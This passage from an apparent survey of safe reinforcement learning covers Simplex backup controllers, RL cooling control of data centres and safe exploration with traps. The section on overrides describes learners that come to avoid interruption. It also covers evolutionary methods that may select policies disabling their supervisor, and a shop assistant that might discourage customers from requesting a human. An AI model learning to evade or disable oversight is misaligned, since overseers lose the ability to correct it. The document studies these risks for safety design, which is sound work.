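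A simpler method is to correct each bad action and train the learner on the correction. Phan and colleagues compared this with penalizing bad actions, using the pendulum. They trained policies for a million steps with each of two RL algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, then tested them from the same 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained on the baseline's substituted actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 trajectories, after about 15 steps on average. The penalized policies never proposed one, and they balanced the pendulum for the full 500 steps each time. Replacing bad actions with random recoverable ones worked no better than using the baseline's.

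This probably happens because the corrected examples contain no evidence that the learner's own proposals were bad. The test stopped each trajectory at the first unrecoverable action, so it measured how much the policies depended on the backup, not how often they would crash with one in place. The paper describes only one training run for each combination of algorithm and method, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

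Three further experiments, all in simulation, tested retraining during use. The last two columns of the table come from tests of the learned controller without its backup, each run from 1,000 starting states.

| System | Runs in which the baseline took over during use | Unrecoverable runs before retraining | Unrecoverable runs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 28 of 2,000 | 976 | 0 |
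| Rover | 456 of 10,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 250 of 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The rover is the most informative case because the researchers deliberately stopped the initial training of the other two controllers early. The rover's controller had already trained for five million steps. About 71,000 retraining updates raised the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training raised it only to 879. Phan and colleagues say retraining helped more because it concentrates on states near the switching boundary, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions.

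Partway through retraining, after 20,000 updates, the rover's average reward was lower than at the start, and more runs timed out. A monitor that restored the old weights at the first drop in reward would have undone the retraining before it improved the rover's performance. Even after retraining, the rover proposed unrecoverable actions in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needed the baseline.

The artificial pancreas doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. No controller can take back an injected dose, so the baseline can only switch the pump off. To account for insulin the body has not yet absorbed, the decision module simulates the patient with the pump off until blood sugar starts to rise again, and rejects the dose if blood sugar would fall dangerously low. The learned controller triggered this check in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The paper reports only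 61 updates, which is puzzling because a learner that updates at every step under the baseline should have made at least 250.

### What a learner learns from being overridden

The penalty in Neural Simplex teaches a learner to avoid being overridden. Developers don't want that when the override is a person pressing an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it back in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, even though its designers want it to fetch boxes in dry weather.

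Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Both Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard RL methods, add the immediate reward r to an estimate of what the next state s′ is worth, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state. Sarsa uses the action that actually happens next, which may be the interruption.

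Suppose that fetching a box is worth 10 to the robot, being carried indoors when it rains is worth 2, and it rains half the time. Ignoring discounting and the immediate reward, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 10, as if nobody ever interrupted, while Sarsa gives it the average, 6. If sorting indoors is worth 7, the Sarsa robot stays inside and the Q-learning robot goes out. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, in the limit, interruptions don't affect the policy Q-learning learns. They show the same for Sarsa after a small change that makes its update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

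The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The number of states must be finite, and the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, so no mistake can be permanent. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state forever. The operator may interrupt more and more often, but not so often that this exploration stops. The proofs cover only the behavior the robot eventually learns, so it could still avoid interruptions for a long time before then. A large neural network that has seen only a small part of its possible situations doesn't meet these conditions.

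*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the more general case in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose. Q-learning disregards the changes. Evolutionary methods, which keep whichever policies earn the most reward overall, favour policies that avoid changes that lower their reward. If an available action disables the supervisor, these methods can select a policy that takes it.

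These results fit the failure of the substituted-action policies on the pendulum. A learner that ignores overrides has no reason to avoid needing them, and DDPG, one of the two algorithms in that experiment, is closely related to Q-learning. Developers therefore have to choose between a learner that ignores its backup and one that tries not to trigger it. Penalties for triggering the backup are fairly safe for the rover, because it can't tamper with the decision module and can avoid the penalty only by driving better. They are riskier when the learner can influence the trigger. If the online shop penalized its assistant each time a human took over a conversation, the assistant might learn to discourage customers from asking for a human.

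### Working without a certified backup

Simplex needs a baseline that engineers have proved safe, and often they don't have one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning computer-controlled equipment), point out that no direct method exists for building one when the system's equations are nonlinear. Their alternative is to check individual plans while the system runs. At each step:

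1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition that is safe to stay in, such as standing still.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every state along the way is safe, the plan replaces the stored one.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays in place.
5. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

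When the rover is 13 metres from its obstacle, the plan "coast for one step, then brake to a stop" needs 12 metres, so the decision module accepts it and the rover coasts. At 11 metres, the same plan would still need 12, so the module rejects it and the rover carries out the rest of the accepted plan by braking. Because the rover always has a plan that has passed the check, both controllers can be wrong without causing a crash. The proof assumes only that the rover starts with a safe plan and that the decision module never accepts an unsafe one.

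Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The baseline was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the original system let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the original system caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

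The method relies on computation during use instead of a proof beforehand, and the computation may be too slow. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft need almost a minute to reach the centre of the circle. The system stays safe when the check is slow, because the aircraft continue with their stored plan, but the advanced controller has less influence over how they fly.

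### Wrong models and missing measurements

All these guarantees are about a model of the equipment, so if the rover's brakes are weaker on ice than in the model, the decision module will let it get too close. For the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues estimated the recoverable region from about 1.2 million simulated runs. In the runs that started inside that region, the baseline never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. When they combined the baseline with a deliberately undertrained RL controller on the course with square corners, the robot strayed 0.936 metres. The randomly generated paths in the earlier simulations had not covered such sharp turns. The robot stayed within its one-metre limit only because the limit left some slack beyond the 0.681 metres seen in simulation.

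Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. For a group of seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues replaced each robot's single predicted path with the set of positions it might reach, given noisy sensors or small disturbances. The calculation took about two milliseconds. But the set grows as the plan extends further ahead, because a stored plan doesn't react to new measurements, so a cautious decision module must reject more plans. Engineers also have to assume the size of the error, and that assumption can become wrong as equipment wears out. Phan and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the equipment departs from its model.

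The decision module also has to know the current state. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that it could observe everything relevant, and Phan and colleagues assume the same. In the artificial pancreas, the state includes the insulin under the patient's skin and in the blood, which a glucose sensor doesn't measure. A real device would have to estimate the amount of insulin in both places, and an error could make a dangerous dose look recoverable.

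Experiments by Nesti and colleagues suggest how engineers can address this on real hardware. Their second test system was a rover that drove along a corridor. The neural network ran on a separate virtual machine, so a fault or cyberattack there could not corrupt the safety software. The monitor and baseline used a laser scanner, which measures distance directly, instead of the camera. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. After such a stop, a person had to approve the return to the neural network.

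For the pendulum in the same study, the monitor checked the current state rather than the predicted one because the processor had little time to spare. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction, but they considered the omission acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was well inside the true one and the pendulum never escaped during their experiments. This is good engineering evidence, but it is weaker than the proof that is usually the reason for using Simplex.

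### Backups for foundation models

Vehicles and robots increasingly use foundation models, large general-purpose models that interpret images and language. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the safety layer for such systems. They recommend letting the model propose any action, but carrying it out only while a monitor can confirm that the conditions for safety still hold. Otherwise the system blocks the action or switches to a verified controller that brakes, hovers or aborts the task.

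The hardest problem is giving the monitor accurate information about the surroundings. A rover's laser scanner returns a distance, but a self-driving car relies on neural networks to recognize pedestrians. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will judge the car safe because its input shows an empty street. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also note that a monitor can't check properties that depend on hidden states or future events, and that a threshold chosen through testing provides no formal guarantee.

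They suggest that perception software should report how uncertain its output is, so that the monitor can tighten its limits and eventually switch to the backup. This would help in fog, when the reported uncertainty should be high, but not when the network misses a pedestrian and reports no uncertainty. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal experimentally.

A menu of fixed answers would make a good baseline for the shop's assistant, but nobody could write down the function f, because no equation predicts how many vouchers it takes before customers come to expect them. Simplex suits cooling plants better, because their operators can measure the temperatures that matter and already have a conventional controller to fall back on.

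## Reinforcement learning on running cooling plants

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut cooling energy by around 40%. The operators found the changes too laborious to make by hand, so by 2018 Google had given the software direct control of cooling at several sites.

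Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe Google's AI system for data centre cooling only in outline, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed RL. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an RL system, BCOOLER, in much more detail. They tested it on two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. They say its core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is some evidence that Google's system also uses RL.

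### What the controller observes and sets

At each site, a chiller plant cools water, which absorbs heat from the indoor air. The chillers work like large refrigerators and pass the heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. A conventional controller follows fixed rules for which machines to run and which target temperatures and flows (setpoints) to use.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. It then chooses 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant uses in those five minutes.

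To choose the settings, BCOOLER uses ten neural networks that started from different random weights. Each predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that 24 limited measurements will reach. The spread of the ten predictions, σ, serves as a measure of uncertainty. Each decision has four steps:

1. BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules.
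2. For each measurement with an upper limit u, it discards any combination where μ + σ > u, μ being the average prediction.
3. In 95% of decisions, it picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power plus σ.
4. In the other 5%, it explores. It chooses at random, favouring combinations with a low predicted power minus σ.

Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F. A prediction of 44.2°F passes with a spread of 0.5, because the sum is below 45, but fails with a spread of 1.0. If two combinations pass, one with a predicted power of 500 kW and a spread of 10 and the other with 505 kW and a spread of 40, BCOOLER normally picks the first, because 500 + 10 is less than 505 + 40. When it explores, it favours the second, because 505 − 40 is less than 500 − 10, and the second might use much less power. It makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them, always among combinations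 that have passed the filter.

The team retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far, so the policy kept changing while the plant was in use.

### Learning without a simulator

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant, and building one for an older building takes more work than its owner can easily justify. They had less than a year of records from the conventional controller, which followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed. As a result, the networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings. Such a model can have a low prediction error and still be useless for choosing settings. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) criticizes researchers in the wider field for rarely connecting the accuracy of their predictions to the energy saved.

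The team therefore built a test from a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling, but less when it needs a lot. The test measured how closely a model's predictions matched these relationships, and it became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The team also trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although the conventional controller had produced about ten times as much.

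Another Google team measured the value of deliberate exploration. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues adjusted the fan speeds and water valves on a live server floor by small random amounts every 30 seconds for three hours, keeping the settings within a range that past data suggested was safe. They capped the size of each change because large changes can wear out the hardware.

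A simple model trained on those three hours then controlled the floor for about a day, at an average cost of 110 units under comparable conditions. A model trained on a week of ordinary logs, 56 times as much data, averaged 118. A third model, trained on three hours of choosing whatever action looked best at the time, averaged 140.

Other operators have avoided learning on live equipment. Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that trains in a physics-based simulator, starting from conditions recorded in real data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider simulators too costly and inaccurate. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they train on logged data instead, using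 a model that builds in some physics.

The disagreement about simulators may stem from differences between the buildings. Meta's data centres share a design, so one simulator can serve many of them, whereas Luo's team worked on a university campus and a shopping complex. The two Google teams had already trained on real cooling systems, within tight limits, when Zhan and colleagues called doing so "nearly impossible".

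### The safeguards

BCOOLER never proposes an action that breaks one of its 59 rules. Nobody can guarantee that the 24 measurements will stay within their limits, because they also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building. Google deliberately limited its data-centre system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings.

Google's system also eliminates actions in which it has low confidence. This helps in unfamiliar conditions, but BCOOLER's confidence estimate measures only how far its ten networks disagree, so it could miss a faulty sensor that causes the same error in all ten.

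Google's controller runs in the cloud and communicates constantly with each site. The local control system there checks every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. In Luo's buildings, the local system could also modify an instruction.

People can override both systems at any time. When Google's operators leave AI control, the on-site rules take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and the transfer is gradual to avoid a sudden change in the equipment.

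BCOOLER handed control back automatically if a measurement went too far past its limit or if no permissible combination of settings remained. Trane and the researchers could also switch it off by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume. Requiring this manual step avoids the repeated switching that can be a problem in Simplex systems.

All of these are fallbacks rather than rollbacks. They also offer less protection than Simplex, because the automatic handover can come after the AI has broken a limit. The handover therefore protects the plant only if that limit is set well short of the point where real harm occurs.

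### The live trials

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each site. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, which gave them similar weather and weekly patterns of use. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads and left out the first two hours after each change of controller.

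BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other, even though the team had tuned that controller beforehand. Savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and there is little left to optimize. Savings grew during the trial, but the researchers can't tell whether this came from learning, software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

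| System | How it learned | Live evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (Gamble and Gao) | Data from the running plants | Compared with performance before AI control | 12% more efficient at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Two commercial sites (Luo and colleagues) | Daily retraining on the live plant | Alternate days for three months per site | 9% and 13% less energy |
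| Google server floor (Lazic and colleagues) | Three hours of random exploration | About a day, against a week of conventional control | About 9% lower cost |
| Commercial data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | Logged data | 2,000 hours of experiments | 14–21% less cooling energy |
| One Meta region (Meta) | Simulator | Pilot since 2021 | 20% less fan energy, 4% less water |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, Meta's figure covers only the supply fans. Zhan and colleagues note that fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a fan needs to run only about 7% slower to use 20% less power. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns operators that such figures may be a poor guide to savings at their own sites. The Luo trial is the most convincing of the five because it alternated the two controllers over a long period.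 Google compared its results with its own past, so other changes at its data centres may have affected its figure.

There is less evidence on safety. Zhan and colleagues report no violations in their 2,000 hours, and Meta says temperatures stayed within specification. BCOOLER kept most measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that the team had set too tightly. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Gamble and Gao say how often the conventional controller had to take over, so we can't tell from their accounts how reliably the fallback works.

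### What makes a live plant difficult

A plant that records data every five minutes produces only about 300 examples a day, and the building's manager expects the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. A bad setting tried during learning also wastes electricity or makes people uncomfortable. To keep a learner out of unsafe states while it explores, *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing each unsafe action by the smallest amount that makes it safe. In the pendulum experiments with Neural Simplex, policies trained on corrected actions kept needing correction, which suggests a drawback to this approach.

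Some actions also have effects well beyond BCOOLER's 15-minute forecast. A change in water flow takes about five minutes, but the chillers must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, a controller has to check that the others can meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo's team used hand-written rules for this decision. They let the conventional system set the order in which the chillers start, because that order can change only every few weeks.

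The plant also changes. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make chillers less efficient, and cleaning reverses this at once. Sensors drift, stick at one value or stop reporting. BCOOLER filled short gaps with recent readings, but the team discovered some faults only by watching its performance closely or seeing it lose control of the plant.

One of BCOOLER's successes shows how these changes could complicate a rollback. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, whose reading was limited to 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the networks learned the new relationship. Reloading last month's networks wouldn't help, because they would still add the 2°F.

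### What the conventional controller inherits

When the conventional controller takes over, it restores a familiar way of running the plant, but it can't undo wear on the machines and has to remove any heat that has built up. Luo's team ignored the first two hours after each handover because the previous controller's effects could carry over into the next one's results. On a hot afternoon, the chillers may have little spare capacity to bring the temperature back down. If BCOOLER's rules have just switched a chiller off, the two-hour limit could also delay restarting it.

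These problems are usually manageable in an office or a shopping centre, where heat builds up slowly and a slightly warm room does little harm. The plant also had a backup that many live systems lack, a conventional controller that had run it alone before BCOOLER was installed.

Newer data centres leave less time to react. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI cooling control, says in a press release that the power demand of large GPU clusters can jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while conventional liquid cooling takes three to five minutes to respond. Its RL agent monitors the power supply to the racks and adjusts the cooling before the coolant warms up. In tests on working clusters, the company says, this reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional control. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are now extending the system across CoreWeave's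 liquid-cooled fleet.

Phaidra also says that steadier temperatures allow operators to run warmer cooling water, which saves energy. Operators have until now overcooled their data centres as a buffer against sudden heat, and warmer water reduces that buffer. If the agent failed during a surge in demand, the conventional controller would take over with its usual delay and a smaller buffer, and the GPUs might have to slow down to avoid overheating.

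## What can be proved about exploration when mistakes are permanent

Most mistakes that BCOOLER could make were temporary, because the conventional controller could cool an overheated room again. By contrast, a robot car that has crashed at high speed is in a trap, a state from which a learner can never get back to good performance. RL finds out what actions do by trying them, so the question is whether a learner can discover which actions lead to traps without taking them.

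### Two doors

Without outside information, a learner can't guarantee that it will avoid a permanent mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", which can be pictured as two doors that look the same. One leads to a room that gives a high reward forever, and the other leads to a room that gives a low one. Neither room has an exit.

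Suppose the good room gives a reward of 1 a day for 100 days and the bad room gives nothing. A learner that opens the left door with probability p collects 100p on average if the good room is on the left, and 100(1 − p) if it is on the right. No value of p makes both averages higher than 50, although a learner that knew which room was good would collect 100. If the corridor gives 0.3 a day, the learner can safely collect 30 by staying there, but then it never finds the good room.

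Restoring a checkpoint doesn't help a learner that has made a permanent mistake. The environment stays in the bad state, and the restored policy has also lost the record of which action led there.

The problem becomes manageable if somebody can reset the environment as well. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) analyses such a case. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of RL.) A wrong first action sends the learner to a "cemetery" state, where it gets no reward until the next episode. If only one of ten first actions is safe, any algorithm can lose at least two and a half episodes' worth of reward. But a learner that tries each action once loses at most nine episodes' worth, however many episodes it runs. Without resets, the learner would lose all future reward after its first wrong action.

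Theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Many algorithms guarantee that the average regret per step shrinks to zero, but nearly all these guarantees assume either regular resets or an environment without traps. The second assumption usually means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Some authors call such an environment ergodic, while others call it communicating and reserve "ergodic" for a stricter condition. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still makes this assumption.

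### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Theorists can also allow traps and judge the learner only by what it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, a learner in the bad room performs perfectly, because no other policy would earn more there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard is dangerous.

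Their environments include anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, with no resets. After a history h, let V^π(h) be the discounted average of the future rewards, each between 0 and 1, that policy π would earn. Let V*(h) be the most that any policy could earn from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

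V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history grows.

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the "No Heaven" assumption). Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognizable situations in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability.

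If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its ordinary abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof has two steps, illustrated here by a robot in a factory with a red button. Each press of the button has a 1% chance of destroying the robot.

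1. Suppose the robot presses the button ten times and then never again. Imagine a second factory that is identical except that the eleventh press brings maximal reward forever. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it would stop after ten presses there too and miss the reward forever. That contradicts its guarantee, which covers every computable environment. The same argument applies to any number of presses, so the robot must keep returning to the button.
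2. The chance of surviving n presses is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it tends to zero.

The first step needs the No Heaven assumption because a robot already earning nearly the maximum would miss almost nothing by leaving the button alone. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about situations that keep occurring at a steady rate.

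Even a rollback before the fatal press wouldn't save the robot, because the earlier version has the same guarantee and would also return to the button.

### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem covers only agents that are guaranteed to approach the optimum in every computable environment, including absurd ones. It does not apply to an agent whose designer rules out the second factory in advance. It also does not establish when the destruction would happen. BCOOLER chose only among settings that had passed its filter, and nobody claimed that it would find the best policy in every possible environment.

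Cohen and colleagues go further and conclude that safe exploration is a fundamental problem that progress in AI won't easily solve. That follows if capable agents need something close to asymptotic optimality. If they can do well without it, the theorem is mainly a reason for designers not to require it.

An agent that weighs up its uncertainty can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, action A always pays 0.5. Action B pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else it never pays. The agent starts with a 50% belief that B never pays and a 25% belief that it pays immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, the current step makes up a tenth of the total value. Trying B once at the start and keeping to whichever action then looks better is worth

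0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats the 0.5 from always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that B never pays rises to 102/103, or 99%. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying B. If B starts paying at step 150, the agent will never find out.

This agent avoids the endless button-pressing, but it isn't safe in general, because it will still open the left door if it starts out too optimistic about that door.

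### A budget for experiments

Companies often have a policy that works adequately and want to know how much they can afford to experiment. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that at every time t

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned by then.

The baseline is the existing policy, and α is the fraction of its earnings that the company is willing to risk. Suppose the online shop's old assistant earns £100 a day and α is 0.05. The floor then rises by £95 a day, so each day with the old assistant adds £5 to a budget for experiments.

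| End of day | What the shop ran | Total earned | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | £100 | £95 | £5 |
| 10 | Baseline | £1,000 | £950 | £50 |
| 19 | Baseline | £1,900 | £1,805 | £95 |
| 20 | Experiment that earns nothing | £1,900 | £1,900 | £0 |
| 30 | Baseline again | £2,900 | £2,850 | £50 |

The shop needs 19 ordinary days to pay for one experiment that might earn nothing. An experiment certain to earn at least £60 needs only seven days. If a new policy turns out to earn £110 a day, it adds £15 a day to the budget, so the shop can run its next experiments sooner.

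The algorithm doesn't know in advance how much reward a new policy will earn, so it uses a pessimistic estimate. It runs the new policy only if that estimate keeps the total above the floor, and otherwise runs the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues tested this on a simulated stockroom that held up to six items. Their algorithm's total never fell below the floor in the first 15,000 steps, while the same learner without the constraint often fell below it. The constraint slowed learning at the start, especially when α was small.

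This guarantee assumes an ergodic environment, so it doesn't cover traps. Garcelon and colleagues warn that an experiment can leave the system in a state where even the baseline performs badly. Suppose the shop ends an experiment with £150 left in its budget, but the experiment has driven away customers for good and the old assistant now earns only £80 a day. The floor still rises by £95 a day, so even with the old assistant fully restored, the budget shrinks by £15 a day and runs out after ten days.

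*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) sets a stricter condition. The expected reward must stay close to the baseline's in every episode, so a learner can't use good results in earlier episodes to make up for a terrible one. If each day were an episode, this would forbid the experiment on day 20, but not necessarily one that did well on the day and drove customers away afterwards.

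### Testing a new policy on old data

Safe policy improvement adds a gate to offline RL: developers deploy a policy trained on logged data only if they can show with high confidence that it beats the old one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound on the improvement:

lower bound = V(new) − V(old) − z σ/√n

The two V terms are average rewards estimated from n test records that the developers kept out of training. σ is the spread of the estimated differences, and z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. If the shop's new assistant appears to gain 0.05 stars and σ is 1, then 400 records give a bound of −0.032, and the shop keeps the old assistant. With 2,500 records the bound is +0.017, and the shop can switch. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar rule to driving policies, and each policy that passes becomes the baseline for the next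 round.

Developers can also restrict what the new policy may change. *Policy Learning with Abstention* lets the learner decline to choose in uncertain cases and uses the baseline's choice instead. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the old policy wherever the log contains too few examples. If the threshold is 50 examples and the log has only three refunds for a certain kind of complaint, the new assistant will give such refunds exactly as often as the old one did.

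All this takes data, and *The Certification Exponent* (2026) proves how much. It treats the test as a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with a stake of 1, bets on each logged episode, and approves the policy once the stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong approval. Any sound test needs on average at least

log(1/δ) / K*

episodes. K* measures how easily the log distinguishes the real situation from the most similar one in which the new policy is no better. If K* is 0.01, the best possible stake grows by about 1% per episode, and reaching 20 (for δ = 0.05) takes about 300 episodes. For δ = 0.001 it takes about 690. If the evidence per episode is half as strong, both numbers double.

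These methods protect against traps only as far as the log contains evidence of them. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent harm and the old policy took it 2,500 times, there is a 78% chance that the log contains no instance of that harm. The new policy could then take the action far more often and still pass the test.

A candidate policy that fails the test never goes live, so there is nothing to roll back. If a harmful one passes, the developers can restore the old policy, but they know its performance only under the conditions in which they collected the log, and those conditions may no longer exist.

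### Asking a mentor

A learner can find out about a trap without entering it by asking someone who already knows about it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They proved that the chance of a handover falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

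In a test on a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of containing a trap, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

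*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and multiplies the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps. A good average payoff is not enough, because a surgical robot that avoids catastrophe in 99.9% of operations has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a catastrophe. The goal is for the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor, while the learner asks the mentor for help in an ever smaller share of steps.

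Their first result is that this is impossible in general. In a numerical version of their proof, situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. A learner faces a million situations and asks the mentor 1,000 times, so it must guess in at least 9,000 of the sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

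The goal becomes achievable with two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a spot of 3.1 millimetres. The learner normally follows its own policy, but it asks for help if it has no record of the mentor choosing its intended action in a sufficiently similar situation.

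This first paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe, which a learner might do while achieving very little. The 2025 paper extends the result to earning reward in environments with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and then acts independently. A learner in the bad room is compared with a mentor in the good one, so ending up in the bad room counts against the learner. They prove that the learner's average shortfall and how often it asks for help both go to zero, and believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states.

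The price is a great many questions. Over T steps, the number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps with one measurement allow about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With ten measurements the figure is 53%, and it would take 10²² steps to bring it down to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do.

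If an operator rolls the learner back to an old copy, that copy lacks the mentor's more recent answers. It will send the mentor the same questions again, which is safe but wastes the mentor's time. If the operator restores only the policy and keeps the record of answers, the mentor doesn't have to repeat them.

### Learning the way back

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a robot to undo its own actions. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy learns to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. Before the robot carries out an action, the program estimates how likely the reset policy is to succeed afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

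Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

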